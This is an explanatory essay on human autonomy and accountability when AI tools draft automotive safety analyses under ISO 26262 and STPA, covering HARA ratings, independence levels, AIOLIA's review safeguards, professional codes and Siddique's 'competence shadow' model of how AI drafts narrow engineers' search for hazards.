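# Human autonomy and accountability when AI assists vehicle safety engineering

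## How vehicle safety decisions are made and where AI is used

Vehicle safety engineers work out how a vehicle function could hurt someone and what must prevent it. They mostly produce documents: lists of hazards, ratings of risk, requirements for hardware and software, test reports, and a written argument that the finished function is safe enough for the road. Large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and generate more of it) can draft much of this, and carmakers and research institutes are building tools that do. People still approve the documents, and a named person still signs for the release. It is an open question whether those approvals still reflect the engineers' own judgement, and who is accountable if a flawed draft contributes to an injury. These issues are hard to discuss without knowing who decides what on the way from an idea to a car on sale.

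Automatic emergency braking is a useful example to follow through this process. It watches the road ahead with cameras and radar, and applies the brakes when a collision is close and the driver has not reacted. *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data* (Nouri, 2026), a doctoral thesis supported by Volvo Cars, cites Swedish data from 2010 to 2014 in which cars with Volvo's collision-avoidance system had a 28 percent lower rate of rear-end frontal collisions than cars without it. Such systems can also injure people by braking hard when there is no danger or by failing to brake when there is.

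### Hazards with and without a malfunction

Two international standards divide these dangers between them. ISO 26262, whose current edition dates from 2018, covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Examples include a software bug that commands full braking on an empty road and a failed chip that blocks the brake command. The part of the standard on management, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it works as designed.

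ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, a field called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The sensors may not see well enough, the algorithm may misread a scene, or the display may mislead the driver. For example, a camera may mistake the shadow of a bridge for a stationary lorry, and the car then brakes as designed. Nouri describes a real case in which a collision with another vehicle pushed a pedestrian into a robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian, slowed, misjudged where the person was, and then moved on, dragging them. Investigators found neither a hardware nor a software failure.

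Under ISO 21448, engineers set acceptance criteria in advance, such as a maximum of one hazardous event in a given number of kilometres. They then gather evidence from analysis and testing, and change the design if the evidence falls short. A team working on emergency braking needs both this standard, which covers errors such as misreading a shadow, and ISO 26262, which covers faults such as software bugs, because either kind of problem can make the car brake unexpectedly in front of another driver.

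### The people in charge and the description they start from

A company begins an ISO 26262 project by appointing a project manager and a safety manager. According to Omnex's *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a training course that goes through the standard clause by clause, the project manager has the responsibility and authority to ensure that the safety activities happen and that the project complies with the standard. The project manager also makes sure that someone fills the role of safety manager, who plans and coordinates the safety work and tracks it against a safety plan. One person may hold both roles, and a company may split the safety manager's role among several people. If a supplier develops the brake controller and a carmaker integrates it, each appoints its own safety manager.

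A safety manager organises the work, but the engineers who do the analysis make many of the judgements that determine how safe the car will be, and whoever signs for the release makes the final decision.

Engineers then write the item definition. The standard uses "item" to mean the function under development together with the systems that realise it. For emergency braking, this document sets out what the function does, the conditions in which it operates, the laws that apply, the function's boundary and what engineers assume about neighbouring systems. All later work depends on this document. If it omits towing a trailer, engineers at later stages have no reason to ask how hard braking affects a trailer.

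### Rating the risk

The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Safety engineers identify how each function could go wrong, using prompts such as "no function", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late" and "unintended". They then combine each malfunction with driving situations. A combination that could hurt someone is called a hazardous event, and the engineers give it three ratings.

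Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light and moderate injuries) and S2 (severe injuries, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or fatal). Exposure is the share of driving in which the situation arises, regardless of how often the part fails. Each exposure class covers roughly ten times as much driving as the one below it. E2 is under 1 percent of operating time, E3 is 1 to 10 percent, and E4 is more than 10 percent. Controllability is the chance that the driver or other people at risk can still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99 percent of them can usually avoid it, at C2 at least 90 percent can, and at C3 fewer than 90 percent can.

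A fixed table turns the ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest), which sets how strict all later safety work must be. The result QM, for quality management, means that the company's ordinary quality system is enough. For the highest severity, S3, Omnex gives the following results:

| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
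| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

At S2 every entry drops by one level, and at S1 by two, but never below QM. When all three ratings are 1 or higher, their sum therefore determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM.

Suppose an emergency braking system brakes hard on a clear motorway with another car close behind. The ratings here are illustrative; a real team would justify each one with accident statistics and tests. A rear impact at motorway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Motorway driving makes up more than a tenth of average operating time, so exposure is E4. The engineers judge that at least nine in ten following drivers would brake or swerve in time, but not ninety-nine in a hundred, so controllability is C2. The ratings add up to nine, which gives the event ASIL C.

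Changing one rating can change the result. If the engineers expect the following drivers to react better and choose C1, the result falls to ASIL B. If they expect them to react worse and choose C3, it rises to ASIL D. If someone narrows the situation to a wet motorway, exposure may fall to E3, where Omnex lists wet roads, and the result is again ASIL B. A one-step disagreement about how other drivers react can therefore affect dozens of engineering tasks. By Omnex's approximate count, the standard's tables highly recommend 80 methods at ASIL B, 130 at C and 150 at D. The hardware must catch 90 percent of single-point faults at B, 97 percent at C and 99 percent at D.

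The ratings are less certain than the table makes them look. For C2, the accepted evidence is a test with 20 valid runs, all of which pass. That supports a controllability of 85 percent with 95 percent confidence (if only 85 percent of drivers could cope, twenty successes in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time), which is somewhat short of the 90 percent in the definition. For C1, a test would need so many participants that engineers may have to rely on expert judgement instead. Exposure ratings depend on how finely engineers divide the driving situations, because narrower situations are rarer and so get a lower ASIL. Omnex warns against this as a way to lower the values arbitrarily. The arithmetic is exact, but its inputs are the opinions of a few people who have thought hard about the function, and an AI draft may now supply the first version of those opinions.

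### Looking for unsafe control

Unlike HARA under ISO 26262, which starts from malfunctions, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how a system is controlled, and it can find problems even when every component works. Nouri describes four steps. First, engineers name the losses they want to prevent (for safety, only loss of life or injury) and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw a control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. Third, they identify unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular situation. Fourth, they ask what could cause each unsafe control action.

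Engineers use guidewords to search for unsafe control actions. For each command, they ask what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early, too late or out of order, stops it too soon, or applies it too long. In emergency braking, one unsafe control action is to stop commanding the brakes while the car is still closing on a pedestrian. A component fault could cause this, and so could a fault-free tracking algorithm that loses the pedestrian for half a second behind a parked van. The engineers then write a constraint to prevent it, for instance that the controller must keep braking until it has positive evidence that the path is clear.

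STPA does not rate its findings by severity, exposure or controllability (the S, E and C classes), so a team that uses it for an ISO 26262 project still has to determine an ASIL for each hazardous event.

### From safety goal to safety case

Each hazardous event with an ASIL gets a safety goal, a top-level requirement in plain functional language. In the motorway example, the goal might be that the vehicle shall not brake hard unless a collision is imminent. The goal inherits the event's ASIL. Engineers derive more detailed requirements from it, first for the function, then the system, then hardware and software. As ISO explains, these normally inherit the same ASIL. Developers build to the requirements, test engineers integrate and check the parts, and a safety validation in the vehicle tests the goal itself. The validation also covers the assumptions about human behaviour, so the guess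 about following drivers should be checked against some evidence before the car goes on sale.

All of this goes into the safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the function is acceptably safe. ISO 26262 has no provision for third-party certification and requires a safety case instead. Omnex divides the safety case into requirements, argument and evidence. It says safety cases are often subjective, since they aim to persuade the parties to accept a position that nobody can prove. ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, warns that verbal statements are not enough to show compliance.

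Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) point out in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* that a safety case sets out, before release, who must do what to keep the system safe. After an accident, investigators can use it to check whether everyone did what they should have done. If AI drafted part of the safety case, investigators may one day read that part for the same purpose.

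### Who checks whom

ISO 26262 requires three kinds of check, called confirmation measures, by someone other than the person who did the work. A confirmation review examines whether a document, such as the HARA or the safety case, meets the standard's requirements. A functional safety audit examines whether people follow the processes they planned. A functional safety assessment examines whether the function has achieved safety, and ends with a recommendation to accept, accept with conditions or reject. After a rejection, the team has to make corrections and repeat the assessment.

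Four levels set how far the checker must stand from the author:

- I0: the company should carry out the check, and if it does, a different person from the author must do it.
- I1: the check is mandatory, and a different person must do it.
- I2: someone from a different team must do it, who does not report to the same direct superior.
- I3: someone from a different department or organisation must do it, independent of the authors' department in management, resources and release authority.

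Which level applies depends mostly on the ASIL. Omnex reproduces the standard's table, from which these rows come:

| Check | QM | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the HARA | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the functional safety concept | none | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Review of the safety case | none | I0 | I1 | I2 | I3 |
| Audit and assessment | none | none | I0 | I2 | I3 |

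The top row of the table shows that the HARA gets the most independent reviewer whatever its result. The other checks depend on the HARA's ratings, so an underestimate weakens the checks that might have caught it. Suppose the motorway event is the most serious event for the function and deserves ASIL C, but the HARA wrongly rates it B. The safety case then goes to a colleague who may be on the same team, and the audit and assessment are recommended instead of required. A low rating does not remove the review of the HARA itself, which expressly covers whether the ASIL and QM ratings are correct. If AI drafts the HARA, a great deal therefore depends on that one reviewer.

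Release is the last step. Before it can be approved, the safety case and the reports from the confirmation measures must be available, and there must be enough evidence to be confident that the function is safe. The release record includes the responsible person's name and signature, the versions and configuration, and the date. This is the most consequential sign-off (a named person's recorded approval) in the process. The signatory will have read only a fraction of what the signature covers. This was true long before language models, and such a sign-off works only if the people who produced and checked the documents understood them.

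### Where AI now enters

AI tools have appeared at almost every step just described. *LLM-Human Co-Engineering to increase efficiency of Safety Engineering Processes (HARA)* describes one of the clearest examples at the HARA stage, a tool called LASAR from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. A language model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the sorting. The model then proposes severity, exposure and controllability ratings for a given hazard in a given situation, with reasons and real-world examples. The engineer reviews each proposal and changes or approves it, and the software writes the result into the HARA table. Fraunhofer IESE reports that the detailed reasoning made engineers more confident in the quality of their HARA. A persuasive explanation raises confidence whether or not the rating is right, so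 this result does not show that the ratings were better. The institute holds that language models are not reliable enough to oversee safety-critical work alone, though its description rests on work from 2024 and models have improved a great deal since.

Nouri's 2026 thesis presents a prototype in which several language-model agents together produce a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). The thesis also covers models that propose alternative strategies against a failure during requirements work, generate code that gets a first check in simulation before engineers receive it, and read incident reports and images from the road for monitoring. Its stated purpose is speed, because a car whose software changes every few weeks needs its safety analysis updated as often. The thesis looks for both ways to do that with less engineer involvement and safeguards for doing so.

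AI4SDV, a European project with more than 50 partners from industry and academia, is building an open set of AI-assisted tools for developing vehicle software. According to *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), from the science news service idw, the planned uses include generating code and tests and finding errors in system architectures. Fraunhofer IESE is studying how AI can extract safety knowledge from standards and project documents, work out how a design change affects safety, and link safety cases across documents, all tasks in which a reviewer looks for gaps. It is also studying how engineers can check and correct what the AI produces. Jan Reich, who heads the institute's safety engineering department, argues that there is little point in writing software much faster if the safety case follows months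 later.

Chemello (2026), in *GM Fully Believes AI Will Help Make Its Cars Better And Faster*, reports that General Motors already uses AI to help design vehicles. This does not establish that GM's safety engineers take their hazard ratings from an AI model.

It is much harder to tell how much AI is used than whether its use is growing. AI4SDV's goal of AI support for up to 80 percent of engineering tasks is long-term and covers engineering in general. LASAR and the Volvo-supported work show what institutes and carmakers have built and tried. None of this is enough to estimate what share of the HARAs behind cars now on sale began as an AI draft. The share may be small, but it could also be larger than companies advertise, because an engineer can paste an item definition into a general-purpose chatbot without a formal project or public announcement.

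The existing rules address AI use only indirectly. ISO 26262 has a rating, called the tool confidence level, for how far engineers may rely on a software tool. The part of the standard that contains this rule is being revised. A draft, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so the 2018 text still applies. The independence levels measure organizational separation between people. An author and a reviewer in different departments can satisfy I3 while relying on the same language model, and both could then miss a hazard that the model tends to miss. AI also makes it easier to divide scenarios too finely, which is an old problem, because a model can list hundreds of driving situations with almost no effort.

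### Five words that are easy to confuse

Arguments about AI in safety work often go wrong because people use autonomy, oversight, responsibility, accountability and liability interchangeably. A hypothetical case shows how they differ. An AI tool drafts the HARA for emergency braking and rates the controllability of unintended motorway braking as C1, which gives ASIL B. An engineer has doubts but approves the rating. The rating is too optimistic, so the later safety work is not rigorous enough, and a driver dies in a rear-end crash.

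Professional autonomy is the engineer's ability to form an independent judgement about a safety rating, such as a C1 controllability rating, and to act on it, if necessary by refusing approval. ISO 26262 partly supports this by requiring the organisation to give people with safety duties enough authority to fulfil them. An engineer who knows that an objection will make the project miss its launch date, and who expects to be penalised for it, has less autonomy than this requirement suggests.

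Human oversight is the practical ability to understand, question, change or reject what the AI proposes. Here it requires, among other things, time to read the reasoning, access to the driver tests, and enough knowledge of motorway braking to notice that 99 percent is a bold claim. An engineer with 400 rows to approve in an afternoon may have full authority to reject them but too little time for real oversight of any.

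Responsibility is the loosest of the five terms. Ryan Conmy and colleagues divide it into kinds, drawing on a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a job, here the duty to rate hazards carefully. Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. The engineer contributed, and so did the AI tool, since objects and events can be causes. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and causing something is generally necessary for it but not enough. Legal responsibility mostly means liability. Capacity responsibility is the mental capacity to be liable or blameworthy, which Conmy and colleagues assume current autonomous systems lack.

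Ryan Conmy and colleagues give an example similar to the case of the AI draft. Engineers train a road-sign classifier on a public database of more than 100,000 images, some of them wrongly labelled. The curators never expected anyone to use the database for safety, and the engineers could not check every image by hand. When a car misses a stop sign, Ryan Conmy and colleagues hesitate to blame the curators and suggest that the fault may lie with the engineers who chose an unsuitable source. By the same reasoning, some of the blame for an error in the HARA would fall on whoever decided to use the AI tool, who may not be the engineer who approved the row.

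Accountability is the duty to explain and justify the decision to others and to face consequences for it. The engineer must be able to tell an assessor, an employer or an investigator why C1 seemed right. Saying "the tool proposed it" explains the choice but does not justify it. Liability is legal responsibility for the harm, enforced through compensation or punishment. A company can be liable even when no individual is to blame, and an engineer who made a bad mistake may never have to pay anything.

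In large projects, developers, suppliers, managers and regulators may all shape a decision, which can make it difficult, even in principle, to hold anyone responsible for the outcome. Ryan Conmy and colleagues discuss this difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. AI drafts add to it because they can cause harm, but an AI cannot be held accountable. If nobody involved had enough knowledge or control to be blamed fairly, the result is a responsibility gap.

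### Four views of how to keep responsibility

People who have thought about AI in this work disagree about what should follow, and their positions fall into four broad views.

- The engineer decides and AI only assists, so responsibility stays with the person who reviews the draft and signs it.
- Reviewing an AI draft weakens the engineer's own analysis, because seeing the machine's answer first narrows what the engineer goes on to look for, an effect that Umair Siddique calls the competence shadow.
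- Human attention is too unreliable to catch most errors in AI drafts, so automatic checks and formal qualification of the tools should carry more of the load.
- Engineers can fairly answer only for what they were able to understand and control, so accountability should also reach the managers, employers and tool makers who set the conditions of their work.

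## The view that the engineer decides and AI only assists

On this view, AI tools may draft hazards, risk ratings and requirements, but a qualified engineer must examine and approve everything before it enters the safety case. The engineer can accept, change or reject each suggestion, and is accountable for the result in every case. Some people who build such tools hold this view. In *Concept-Guided LLM Agents for Human-AI Safety Codesign*, Geissler, Roscher and Trapp (2024) presented an early AI agent that traces how faults spread through a driving system and suggests which components to duplicate. They wrote that humans must ultimately understand such suggestions and take responsibility for them. Understanding is harder, because an engineer can take responsibility for a suggestion by signing off on it without understanding it.

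### Why a person should decide

An assessor who doubts a controllability rating can ask the engineer which driver tests support it, what alternatives were considered, and what evidence would change it. If the engineer gives a different answer next month, the assessor can ask why. A language model can also answer such questions, often well, but it generates each answer anew, and the answer may not describe how the model arrived at the rating. People also invent reasons after the fact, so this is partly a difference of degree. Still, an assessor can find out whether an engineer read the test report, and an engineer who makes up a reason takes a personal risk.

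Engineers also know things about a project that nobody has written down. They may have heard that a supplier plans to change the radar, or that test drivers found the warning tone easy to miss. This advantage over AI is probably shrinking, since a company can give a model its whole project archive. It will last as long as some relevant knowledge comes only from conversations and test drives.

The argument from duty gives a reason to keep a person in charge even if an AI model rates hazards more accurately than most engineers. An engineer who signs a careless hazard analysis can lose a job, a reputation or, in some professions, a licence, and so has a reason to take care before anyone gets hurt. An AI model has nothing comparable to lose, so accountability would not pass to it if a company removed the engineer.

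However, this argument shows only that some person must answer for the analysis, and that person could be a manager who chose and tested the tool. To conclude that an engineer must decide on every suggestion, we also have to assume that people cannot properly justify a rating they never considered. That is plausible for a rating that determines whether a hazard gets ASIL B or C, but less so for one driving situation in a list of hundreds of near-duplicates. Much of the disagreement with the other views is about how many suggestions need a person's decision.

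### NIT's tool for hazard analysis

AIOLIA, an EU-funded project, has tried to put this view into practice. *Practical ethics for the AI age*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes guidelines that academic, policy and industrial partners created together for six uses of AI. In one of these uses, safety engineers use AI to speed up the approval of software releases. The partners in that case were NIT, an institute that carries out safety analyses for the automotive industry, and the French research organisation CEA. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (Bayerl, Lawlor and colleagues, 2026) describes the case and the resulting measures.

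Carmakers now release software patches and upgrades frequently, but each release must pass checks called safety gates before it can proceed. Some of these checks are manual and may take weeks. Bayerl and colleagues describe cutting corners to release quickly as a growing practice. Engineers already use templates and databases of scenarios and failure modes to save time, and NIT is adding AI suggestions to these aids.

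NIT's tool supports System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) at two points. At the start, the engineer describes the system's architecture in general terms, and the tool returns a first list of control actions and failure modes, with suggestions on how to conduct the analysis. When the analysis is nearly complete, the tool assesses it, identifies remaining gaps and suggests fixes. For emergency braking, the first list might include "apply the brakes", "release the brakes" and "warn the driver". The later check might find that the analysis omits the case of a driver who presses the accelerator while the system is braking.

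The early list puts the engineer's independence at greater risk than the late check, because it can create what Siddique calls a competence shadow. By the time of the late check, the engineer has already done an analysis to compare with the tool's suggestions.

NIT is beginning to use the tool in preliminary studies, with an independent manual analysis running in parallel. Comparing the two shows which hazards the AI-assisted analysis missed and which only it found, but it can't reveal a hazard that both missed. Adding the slower manual analysis is also expensive. NIT wants the tool to become part of every STPA analysis, and a full manual duplicate each time would cancel the saving.

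### The measures that AIOLIA proposes

The partners chose three ethical principles for the case and divided each into three components.

| Principle | Components |
|---|---|
| Robustness and reliability | Technical robustness and resilience; reliability through lifecycle testing and monitoring; fairness in safety assurance |
| Human oversight | Human oversight and controllability; accountability and traceability of safety decisions; transparency of safety-critical performance and limits |
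| Over-reliance and deskilling | Keeping engineers' own skills and expertise alive; feedback through which people and the tool learn from each other; company policies for sharing responsibility |

Two of these names can mislead. "Controllability" here means people's control over the AI tool, not the C rating in a HARA. "Fairness" means applying the same safety criteria to all road users and conditions. For example, a tool trained on few examples of pedestrians at night might underrate the danger to them. In the detailed appendices, Bayerl and colleagues add training as a tenth component.

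Many of the measures concern records. The tool should log every AI recommendation, what the engineer did with it, and details such as the model version, the dataset and the time. The team should be able to reproduce any past analysis from archived versions. At least one reviewer and one responsible engineer should digitally sign every final report. The Embassy of Good Science's *A case study on safety engineers using AI tools*, a short public summary of the NIT case, adds that engineers should document why they accepted, modified or rejected each recommendation.

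In the interface that Bayerl and colleagues propose, engineers must write a comment whenever they rate a suggestion as anything other than "Correct and Useful". Agreeing takes only a click, which is less work than disagreeing and gives a tired engineer a reason to agree. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, they recommend that users also justify acceptance, which removes this imbalance but means more writing.

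Other measures aim to ensure that engineers actually review the tool's suggestions. The interface should have no button for approving many entries at once, and it should mark uncertain suggestions by colour so that engineers can focus on them. Directing their attention matters because up to 45 percent of the suggestions can be correct but useless, and engineers tire of reading them. Engineers should be able to pause or override the tool, and it should stop and require human confirmation when its confidence falls below a set threshold.

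The most unusual measure is to have the system plant contradictory unsafe control actions in the list. If an engineer marked one as correct, the system would withhold the report until someone did a deeper review or gave additional authorisation. Bayerl and colleagues give the example of a command to select reverse gear during forward parking, a contradiction that experts missed in an audit because they assumed the AI was right.

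Engineers begin training before they use the tool on real products. A compulsory introduction covers the tool's reliability, its limits and the risk of automation bias, and engineers take a test before and after it. They take refresher courses as the models and standards change. Senior engineers mentor junior ones, and in team sessions, engineers compare their own conclusions with the tool's.

The company would track how often engineers accept, override and correct suggestions. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because an acceptance rate of 99 percent could come from an excellent tool or from an engineer who has stopped reading. Planted errors help to distinguish the two. Bayerl and colleagues also propose an oversight committee of safety, quality, data and human-factors specialists, partly to protect engineers from managers who want to use the tool as a reason to skip manual checks.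 They cite a survey in which 80 percent of experts believed management could misuse the tool to put speed ahead of safety.

Practitioners helped to design these measures, but the project did not test whether they reduce errors. The partners drew them up between July and October 2025 and reviewed them until January 2026. Two of the meetings on the NIT case were called validation sessions, but they were meant to clarify and complete the guidance with the people who had supplied it. Bayerl and colleagues call the result a portfolio of possible measures and warn against treating it as a checklist. They also recommend marking guidance for early-stage AI systems as preliminary. Many of the proposed assessments show only that a measure is in place, for example that the logs are complete or that each report is signed. A company with careless reviewers could pass all of those checks. Planting errors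 is more informative because it shows what share of them reviewers catch.

### What professional codes require

Long before language models, engineers had to decide what their signature meant on work produced by a junior colleague or a drafting program. Professional bodies have extended their rules for signing such work to AI. A detailed example is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). It concerns a hypothetical "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer whose mentor checked their reports until retiring.

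Engineer A uses AI for two jobs. For the first, a report on a contaminant in groundwater, AI software writes the draft, and Engineer A checks the key facts against journal articles, searches for copied phrasing and adjusts the wording. For the second, a set of plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure, Engineer A uses a drafting tool for the first time and gives its output only a cursory review. The client then finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

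The board did not object to the use of AI itself. It accepted that the thorough review had kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control, but it faulted Engineer A for putting the client's confidential data into the software without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It also found that Engineer A had acted unethically by failing to maintain "responsible charge" over the plans before sealing them.

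NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the work from conception to completion. Reviewing finished documents without having been involved in their development does not count. The board compares AI to an engineering intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the output, understand it, and accept it only when it meets their own standards and the profession's.

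The board's treatment of the report does not fit this definition neatly, since the AI software wrote the whole first draft and Engineer A mostly checked it afterwards. Engineer A had observed the site for over a year and had chosen the material that went into the draft, which probably made the difference. If so, a vehicle safety engineer who names the losses, draws the control structure and then asks a tool for candidate unsafe control actions is in responsible charge, but one who receives a finished HARA from an AI system and reviews it at the end is not, however carefully they read it. NIT's first list, which the tool produces from a general description of the architecture, falls somewhere between these cases, depending largely on what the engineer does before asking for it.

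Licensing rules also support this view. An ethics course from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT) summarises the state's rule on responsible charge: the engineer must have the authority to review, change, reject or approve work throughout its development, and must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

NSPE's board is less firm about disclosure. It concludes that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but favours openness when AI plays a substantial part. The reason for disclosure is stronger in vehicle safety, because the independent reviewer of a HARA can direct the checking much better if they know which rows began as AI drafts.

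These codes do not bind every vehicle safety engineer. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* states that its opinions are not legal advice, and a carmaker's employee who signs a release may have no licence or seal. The codes are better evidence of what engineers expect of one another than of whether human decisions make cars safer. Engineers wrote them and have an interest in remaining necessary. The same caution applies to *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, in which Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) drew on a round table at a Brazilian engineering congress and concluded that AI should not replace engineering judgement.

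### What a decision record should show

If the engineer's judgement justifies this arrangement, someone else must be able to see that judgement later. In an invented example, an AI tool proposes a controllability rating of C1 for unintended hard braking on a motorway, and two engineers leave very different records of the same row.

| Field | Record that shows only approval | Record that shows judgement |
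|---|---|---|
| AI proposal | C1 | C1, because following drivers usually keep a safe distance |
| Source of the draft | "AI assistant" | Tool, model version and version of the item definition |
| Evidence examined | Blank | Driver test with 20 valid runs, all passed |
| Decision | Approved | Changed to C2 |
| Reason | "Reviewed, no issues" | "The test supports C2. C1 would need about 300 runs without a failure. The tool's reason ignores dense traffic, where gaps are short." |
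| Open doubts | Blank | "No runs on a wet road. Validation team to cover this." |
| Name and time | Present | Present |

The figure of 300 comes from the chance that *n* drivers in a row would all succeed, which is 0.99 to the power *n* if exactly 99 percent of drivers could cope. That chance first falls below 5 percent at 299 runs, so a test would need that many successes to support C1 with 95 percent confidence. An engineer who knows this can see at once that 20 runs are not enough. The change to C2 also raises the event from ASIL B to ASIL C.

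Both records would pass a check that a named person had approved the row, but only the second gives an assessor something specific to challenge. An assessor could object that the test drivers knew what was coming, or ask whether the validation team ever ran the wet-road test.

An engineer can accept the AI's proposal and still keep a good record. For example, an engineer who accepts exposure E4 might write that motorway driving makes up 22 percent of operating time in fleet data, above the 10 percent threshold. This one-line note shows that the engineer compared the proposal with something other than the tool's own explanation.

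The source of the draft should have its own field because AI tools can fail in ways unrelated to the hazard being analysed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of AI-assisted safety tools, covering the model, the automatic validators, the step that exports the report and the engineer on call. It identifies hazards such as a call to the model that nobody logs, two documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with validation errors unresolved. An engineer could judge every row sensibly and still sign a document that mixes the output of two models.

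Written reasons are weaker evidence than they used to be, because an engineer in a hurry can ask a chatbot to write the justification too, and it will probably read well. A record is therefore most useful as a starting point for questions. An assessor can pick a few rows and ask the engineer to defend them without the tool, which is close to what North Carolina expects of its licensed engineers.

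### When sign-off becomes a formality

Critics of this view agree that engineers should judge each suggestion but doubt that they will. An engineer who must approve 400 rows in four hours has 36 seconds for each, which is hardly enough time to picture the driving situation. Bayerl and colleagues cite an audit in which rushed engineers missed every high-priority error the auditors had planted. Sign-off under time pressure may be worse than none, because managers and assessors will assume that someone has checked the work and may relax their own checks.

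Defenders reply that this is a fault in working conditions, which companies control. Companies can remove bulk approval, plant errors to check who is still reading, and give engineers enough time and the authority to refuse. Abolishing the signature would remove the person who could have said no, and it would not bring back the missing attention.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because every remedy takes time, which the tool was supposed to save. Bayerl and colleagues expect resistance to the slower review for this reason. The extra time may be acceptable. At five minutes a row, reviewing 400 rows takes about 33 hours, or roughly four working days, while the manual checks that the tool is meant to shorten can last for weeks. A company that sets aside four days could have both a real review and a faster release, but setting aside only an afternoon would in effect make the review a formality,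 whatever the company's procedures require.

Spending more time on each row does not solve the problem of omissions, because row-by-row approval covers only what the tool has proposed. An engineer can consider all 400 rows carefully and still miss a hazard, such as hard braking with a trailer, that is missing from both the architecture description and the tool's list. The tool's own check for gaps may miss it too. An analysis by people who have not seen the draft has a better chance of finding it. This is the most expensive of AIOLIA's measures and the hardest to keep up once the early studies end, but a company could keep it for a sample of functions and compare the results with the tool's list to estimate how much the tool leaves out.

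## The view that reviewing an AI draft weakens the engineer's own analysis

Umair Siddique, who set out this view in detail in March 2026, argues that an AI draft can leave out hazards and also make the engineer less likely to think of them. Siddique calls this second effect the competence shadow.

Suppose an AI draft for emergency braking lists thirty plausible hazards involving cameras, radar and brake commands. An engineer starting from a blank page might have thought of hazards involving trailers within ten minutes. After reading the draft, the same engineer is more likely to correct some wording and add another sensor hazard. A check for errors would pass the draft because nothing in it is wrong. The effect overlaps with automation bias, which includes missing what a tool leaves out, but Siddique's main concern is how the draft changes the engineer's own search for hazards.

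### Five kinds of competence

Siddique divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions. The examples here apply them to emergency braking.

- Domain knowledge: how radar, brakes and tyres behave.
- Standards expertise: what ISO 26262 requires of a HARA.
- Operational experience: what has gone wrong with earlier systems on the road.
- Contextual understanding: who will drive this car, where, and with what attached to it.
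- Judgement: deciding whether the evidence supports C1 or only C2.

In Siddique's view, a benchmark score cannot capture this mixture. The right answer depends on the vehicle and its use, no hazard list is complete, and competent, careful engineers can disagree about a rating. Siddique thinks language models are best at work that depends on standards and documentation. The work they can do well changes as models improve and companies give them more project data, so a team would often have to reconsider which tasks to give them.

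### How a draft narrows the search

The model has four mechanisms, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the engineer's ability remains after that mechanism acts.

| Mechanism | Symbol | What happens | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | α | The draft's categories limit which failures the engineer considers | 0.8 |
| Attention allocation | β | Checking rows uses effort that could have gone into looking for new hazards | 0.3 |
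| Confidence asymmetry | η | Engineers drop some of their own findings because the AI's analysis does not support them | 0.7 |
| Time compression | γ | Managers shorten the schedule because the draft arrived so quickly | 0.6 |

A γ of 0.6 means, for instance, that a manager cuts the time for an analysis from 40 hours to 24. Siddique expects the manager to keep making such cuts, because the shorter analysis looks as complete as the longer one and the manager sees no harm.

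All these values, like the detection rates in the main example, are illustrative. Siddique chose them to represent a plausible, moderate effect and did not measure them in safety engineering.

### One engineer reviewing an AI draft

In a hypothetical function with 100 hazards, an engineer working alone with enough time finds 85, a detection rate *h* of 0.85. The AI finds 65, a rate *a* of 0.65. When the AI drafts first, the engineer keeps its 65 hazards and can add only from the 35 it missed. If reading the draft did not weaken the engineer's own analysis, the engineer would find about 30 of those, for a total of about 95.

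The shadow multiplies the engineer's chance of finding each missing hazard by α, β, η and γ. The share of all hazards in the final analysis, *Q*, is then:

*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × αβηγ*h* = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer now finds 3 of the 35 missing hazards instead of 30. Together, the engineer and the AI find 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If *k* engineers review the draft separately, αβηγ*h* becomes 1 − (1 − αβηγ*h*)ᵏ, and three reviewers bring the total to 73.

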